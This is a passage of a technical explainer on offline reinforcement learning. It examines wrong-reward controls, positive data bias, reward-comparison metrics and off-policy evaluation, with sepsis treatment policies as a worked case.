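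The 44.8 is the random policy's return. With only the two wrong-reward runs, the result would be 96.2%.

Shin and colleagues tested learned rewards on datasets with a degradation above 20%. They selected two mazes, a traffic-merging task, halfcheetah-random, and kitchen-complete, in which a robot arm handles kitchen objects. Halfcheetah-random is just below the threshold, at 19.98% before rounding.

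The kitchen degradation percentages do not follow from the printed returns. On kitchen-complete, the intended and zero rewards both gave 0.3, so the degradation should be zero, but the table lists 25%. Rounding could explain that discrepancy, but not the 16.7% listed for kitchen-mixed, where the degradation should also be zero because the average reward gave 0.5 and the intended reward 0.3.

The percentage also depends on the algorithm. It is 0% for BEAR, which did worse than a random policy on maze2d-medium even with the intended reward.

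Li and colleagues propose a different measure, which estimates the positive bias of the data. If $\hat J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return and $J_{\text{worst}}$ is the lowest intended return among policies trained on zero, random and negated rewards, the estimate is

$$\frac{\hat J^*}{\max(\hat J^*-J_{\text{worst}},\,0)}$$

If the best return is 100, the measure is 5 when the worst return is 80 and 1.25 when the worst return is 20. It is infinite when even the worst policy matches the estimated best return, as happens with ATAC on the expert data for hopper and walker2d.

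The next table shows both measures for ATAC's scores, with 100 as the best return. The degradation here uses all three wrong rewards and a random policy.

| Dataset | Degradation | Estimated positive bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| hopper-medium | 0% | 11.8 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 24% | 1.9 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 49% | 1.7 |
| halfcheetah-random | 0% | 1.0 |

The degradation is 0% on both hopper-medium, where ATAC did well without the intended reward, and halfcheetah-random, where it did badly with every reward. The bias estimate distinguishes the two cases.

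The bias estimate can be wrong because it uses only the policies that one algorithm found, while the formal definition of positive bias covers every policy that stays in the data and does well on the training reward. The estimate will be too high if the algorithm avoided bad policies by luck, and too low if training failed for reasons unrelated to the data.

### Choosing datasets on which the reward matters

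In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) used wrong-reward controls to check new datasets before testing reward-learning methods on them. In their own method, LiRE, people place recorded segments in ranked lists, and the method learns a reward from all the comparisons the lists imply.

They trained IQL with the intended reward and with zero, random and negated rewards on 11 Meta-World datasets and three from the DeepMind Control Suite, another collection of simulated robots. The table shows success rates on six of the Meta-World datasets, averaged over six runs. The last two columns come from a separate experiment on the same data, in which an ordinary Bradley-Terry model and LiRE each learned a reward from 500 simulated answers.

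| Task | Intended | Zero | Random | Negated | Ordinary learned reward | LiRE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Press button from above | 88.3% | 12.1% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 67.2% |
| Same, with a wall | 56.3% | 1.7% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 79.1% |
| Close box | 93.4% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% | 51.5% |
| Turn dial | 75.4% | 16.1% | 13.9% | 2.4% | 50.2% | 79.1% |
| Sweep into hole | 78.8% | 24.7% | 23.4% | 0.1% | 24.8% | 49.1% |
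| Open drawer | 100.0% | 25.7% | 22.3% | 0.0% | 98.1% | 99.4% |

All 14 datasets passed, meaning that training with the intended reward worked far better than training with any wrong one. On the walking task from the DeepMind Control Suite, training with the intended reward gave a return of 840, while the wrong ones gave between 29 and 234. Episodes in that suite have a fixed length, so a fall does not end the recording. This probably removes the length bias that helped ATAC on the D4RL hopper and walker2d data.

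Policies trained with the ordinary learned reward succeeded at sweeping 24.8% of the time, but zero rewards did just as well, so that rate is not evidence that the reward model had partly learned the task. At pressing a button from above, the ordinary learned reward did slightly worse than zeros. Insufficient training was part of the problem. When the researchers trained the ordinary model for 5,000 passes through the comparisons instead of 300, success rose to 32.9% at pressing the button and 36.0% at sweeping.

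LiRE clearly got useful information from its comparisons. On a scale where the zero reward scores 0 and the intended reward scores 100, LiRE scores 45 at sweeping and the ordinary model scores 0.1. With the wall in place, LiRE did better than the intended reward, so the intended reward's result is not an upper limit on what IQL can achieve.

These checks used one algorithm with standard settings. A more pessimistic algorithm, tuned for each wrong reward as Li and colleagues did, might do better on the same data.

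Later work has adopted the idea unevenly. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Choi and colleagues' datasets because random or constant rewards do not work on them. *OPRIDE* (2026) includes Li and colleagues' survival-instinct code among the methods it compares.

In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) avoid D4RL for most of their tests because of the survival instinct, but their main comparisons do not include a policy trained on a wrong reward. Without that control, some scores are hard to interpret. For example, three competing methods scored between 780 and 918 on a task where a four-legged robot has to stand, but we can't tell how much of that performance required preferences. In their closest test, they set the weight of the preference loss to zero on two walking tasks, and performance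 was worse than with any positive weight. They also flip a proportion of the preference answers, such as 20%, to simulate human error. Flipping half of them would have made the answers random and provided a full control.

D4RL is still a common benchmark. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) calls D4RL's locomotion datasets the most widely used benchmark in offline RL, and *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) uses human preferences over D4RL recordings to test a reward-learning method.

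### Influence without the intended reward

A policy that changes when its reward labels change has been influenced by them, but the influence may be harmful. Suppose a maze reward marks the wrong corner as the goal. A policy trained on that reward will go straight to that corner, whereas one trained on zero rewards will wander. Comparing the two shows that the reward shaped the behaviour, even though the robot ends up in the wrong place. Rewards that depend on the wrong features, such as the one that made a feeding robot push its spoon past the patient's mouth, can have a very strong harmful influence.

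Both measures also require scoring policies by the intended reward. This is easy in a simulator that supplies that reward, but engineers who doubt their own reward may have no other to score with.

Researchers can test whether the reward affected the policy's actions by training several policies on the real reward labels and several on shuffled ones, then comparing the actions they choose in the recorded states. Training involves chance, so even policies trained on identical labels will differ somewhat. If two policies trained on real labels disagree in 8% of states, and a real-label policy disagrees with a shuffled-label policy in 9%, the reward has probably had little effect. Disagreement of 40% between the two groups would show a clear effect.

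This comparison needs neither the intended reward nor a simulator. However, it counts every disagreement equally, and one different action at a critical moment can matter more than hundreds elsewhere. It also covers only recorded states, so it can miss differences that appear when a policy reaches states outside the data.

### Comparing the rewards themselves

Researchers can also compare two reward functions without training a policy. EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), which Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020, first removes differences due to potential-based shaping. It then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two rewards over a chosen set of transitions and converts it into a distance:

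$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 if the rewards differ only by shaping and a positive scale factor, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if one is the negative of the other.

The distance, like the average error, can be small even when the learned reward is seriously wrong. Suppose again that a worthless action makes up 0.1% of the data and has a learned reward of 1. If the rest of the data is split almost equally between actions worth 0.8 and 0.4, the correlation between the learned and intended rewards is 0.988 and the distance is only 0.08, but the policy will always choose the worthless action.

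A large distance from the intended reward does not always lead to a bad policy. The hopper's negated reward is at the maximum distance, but ATAC still trained a good policy with it on hopper-medium.

STARC, a family of metrics that Skalse and colleagues introduced in 2023, provides upper and lower bounds on the worst-case regret from optimising one reward instead of another. Engineers need the environment's transition probabilities to compute these metrics, and in offline RL they must estimate them from the recordings. The bounds also cover policies in general, including many that a pessimistic algorithm would never choose.

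When the intended reward is unknown, EPIC and STARC can only compare candidate rewards with one another. This is still useful when experts have proposed several candidates, because a large distance shows which proposals most need discussion.

Developers more often judge a learned reward by how many human comparisons it predicts correctly. Choi and colleagues' results add a reason why this can be a poor guide to the policy. Where the Bradley-Terry model compares the exponentials of two segments' total rewards, LiRE compares the totals directly:

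$$P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)=\frac{\hat R(\sigma_1)}{\hat R(\sigma_1)+\hat R(\sigma_2)}$$

Three segments with totals of 1, 2 and 3 under the first model would have totals of about 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1 under the second. Both models predict the same probabilities, so no set of comparisons can distinguish the two rewards. But the gap between the top two segments is 1 under the first model and about 12.7 under the second, and an RL algorithm responds to the size of that gap.

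In the button-pressing task without the wall, LiRE succeeded 67.2% of the time when it used the totals directly and 12.9% when it used their exponentials. With much longer training, the rates were 77.3% and 68.3%. Much of the original gap therefore came from differences in learning speed. The fitted rewards may also have differed in accuracy, since real training does not reproduce the exact equivalence.

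Yang and colleagues found a related problem on two tasks with a walking robot. The rewards they fitted with the Bradley-Terry model clustered around the middle of the scale and did not follow the intended rewards. When they used the fitted rewards to tell a pretrained policy which task to perform, it earned much less reward than when they used the intended ones.

### Off-policy evaluation repeats the reward's errors

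Where nobody can safely run a new policy, engineers often rely on off-policy evaluation. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025), in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the main methods. One of them, importance sampling, gives more weight to recordings in which the behaviour policy happened to act as the new policy would. For $n$ recordings, its estimate is

$$\hat J(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t|s_t)}\Big)\sum_t\gamma^t r_t$$

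where $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy and $r_t$ is the recorded reward, including any errors.

Suppose doctors give a strong dose to 20% of comparable patients and a mild dose to the rest. The recorded reward is 1 if blood pressure improves, although the intended outcome is survival.

| | Strong dose | Mild dose | Doctors' average | New policy, always strong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blood pressure improves | 90% | 60% | 66% | 90% |
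| Patient survives | 70% | 80% | 78% | 70% |

Each patient who received a strong dose gets a weight of $1/0.2=5$, and the others get a weight of 0. The estimate for the new policy is therefore $0.2\times5\times0.9=0.9$, which is correct for blood pressure and looks like a large improvement. The same calculation with survival in place of the reward would show that more patients die under the new policy. Engineers can therefore use off-policy evaluation to detect a bad reward if they test the policy on an important outcome that they did not use in training.

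Long treatments make these estimates unreliable. Doctors who choose a dose every four hours for three days make 18 decisions. A policy that matches the doctor's choice half the time at each step would match all 18 for about one patient in 262,000. With a few thousand patients, the estimate may depend on a handful of them or none at all.

Choosing the policy with the highest estimate also favours policies that are overestimated, just as choosing the answer a reward model scores highest favours answers it scores too highly. Li, Kuhn and Sutter recommend a pessimistic estimate to counter this, but their estimate is pessimistic about how the environment behaves, not about whether the reward is right.

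### Treating sepsis

Treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows how these checks would work in practice. Doctors give patients intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and must keep adjusting the doses. Komorowski and colleagues (2018) trained the AI Clinician, a system that recommends these doses, on intensive-care records with a reward based on survival. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to such advice, calls the AI Clinician the most prominent system of its kind and cites an estimate that sepsis treatment models could reduce mortality from around 13% to around 5%.

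Jeter and colleagues (2019) questioned whether the AI Clinician had learned optimal treatment and examined what it would recommend for individual patients. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) responded with further details of their method in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Examining individual recommendations usefully complements off-policy evaluation, because a good average estimate can hide treatment that doctors would consider dangerous.

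Researchers could test whether the reward shaped the policy by shuffling the survival labels among patients and training the system again. Li and colleagues name healthcare as a field where data may be positively biased, because qualified people make the recorded decisions. A system that stays close to those decisions could therefore look sensible whatever its reward. If it recommended nearly the same doses after training on the shuffled labels, its advice would mostly reflect what doctors already do. The researchers would also have to decide how to treat the end of each record, since a record stops both when a patient dies and when a patient recovers and leaves.

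The choice of reward is itself unsettled, as three other studies of sepsis treatment illustrate:

- *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise* rewards changes in the SOFA score, which measures organ failure, and survival after 90 days.
- *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models* fits a model that predicts the log odds of dying in hospital, and uses the prediction as a cost at every step. It notes that there is little clinical literature on what sepsis treatment should optimise.
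- *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* defines seven rewards from three sets of diagnostic criteria and their combinations.

The log-odds cost may have a flaw similar to the undetermined constant in learned rewards. A patient with a 10% risk of death has log odds of about −2.2, so ten steps at that risk total about −22 and 20 steps total about −44. Because lower costs are better, keeping a low-risk patient in intensive care for longer improves the total unless the calculation corrects for length of stay. Off-policy evaluation with the same cost would also count the longer stay as an improvement.

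Researchers could train a policy on each of the seven diagnostic rewards, then count how often all seven policies choose the same doses for the same patient from the study's 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. If the policies disagree, the choice of reward matters, and doctors would need to decide which one is appropriate. The choice among these seven matters less when the policies agree, though all seven rewards could still share a mistake.

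| Check | What it could reveal about a sepsis policy | What it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining with shuffled outcomes | Advice that mostly copies doctors' existing decisions | A reward that changes treatment for the worse |
| Training on several plausible rewards | Patients whose treatment depends on the choice of reward | An error common to all the rewards |
| Measuring the distance between rewards | Diagnostic criteria that score the same records differently | Whether the difference changes any treatment |
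| Off-policy evaluation on the training reward | A policy that fails to improve even on its own reward | Any fault in that reward |
| Off-policy evaluation on a separate outcome | Better organ scores without better survival | Unrecorded reasons for doctors' decisions |
| Medical review of individual recommendations | Doses that conflict with medical knowledge | Harmful advice that looks reasonable |

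Unrecorded reasons for doctors' decisions could account for some of the benefits that such studies project. *ABC'S of AI* discusses OVISS, a 2025 study that used RL to decide when patients with septic shock should start vasopressin, a vasopressor. Using data from more than 14,000 patients, OVISS projected that following the model would multiply the odds of death by 0.81, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.73 to 0.91. If 30% of patients would otherwise die, that would reduce mortality to about 26%.

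Researchers can ask how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to produce such a result by itself. The usual answer is the E-value, which for a risk ratio $R$ above 1 is

$$E=R+\sqrt{R(R-1)}$$

For a common outcome such as death from septic shock, a standard approximation of $R$ is the square root of the odds ratio, inverted here so that it exceeds 1. This gives $R=\sqrt{1/0.81}=1.11$ and an E-value of 1.46. A factor that made both the treatment choice and the outcome 1.46 times as likely could explain the whole projected benefit. At the weaker end of the confidence interval, the E-value is only 1.27. A doctor's unrecorded impression of how ill a patient looks might plausibly have that much influence.

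Researchers continue to apply offline RL to sepsis. *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy* reports that its policy was associated with lower mortality than the doctors' decisions in recorded test data, and recommends validating the policy on data from elsewhere before any bedside trial. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, trained CQL on one intensive-care database and validated the model on another. Data from other hospitals can show whether a policy depends on local habits or patients. But if researchers calculate the reward the same way for the new data, an error in its definition will affect both sets of results.
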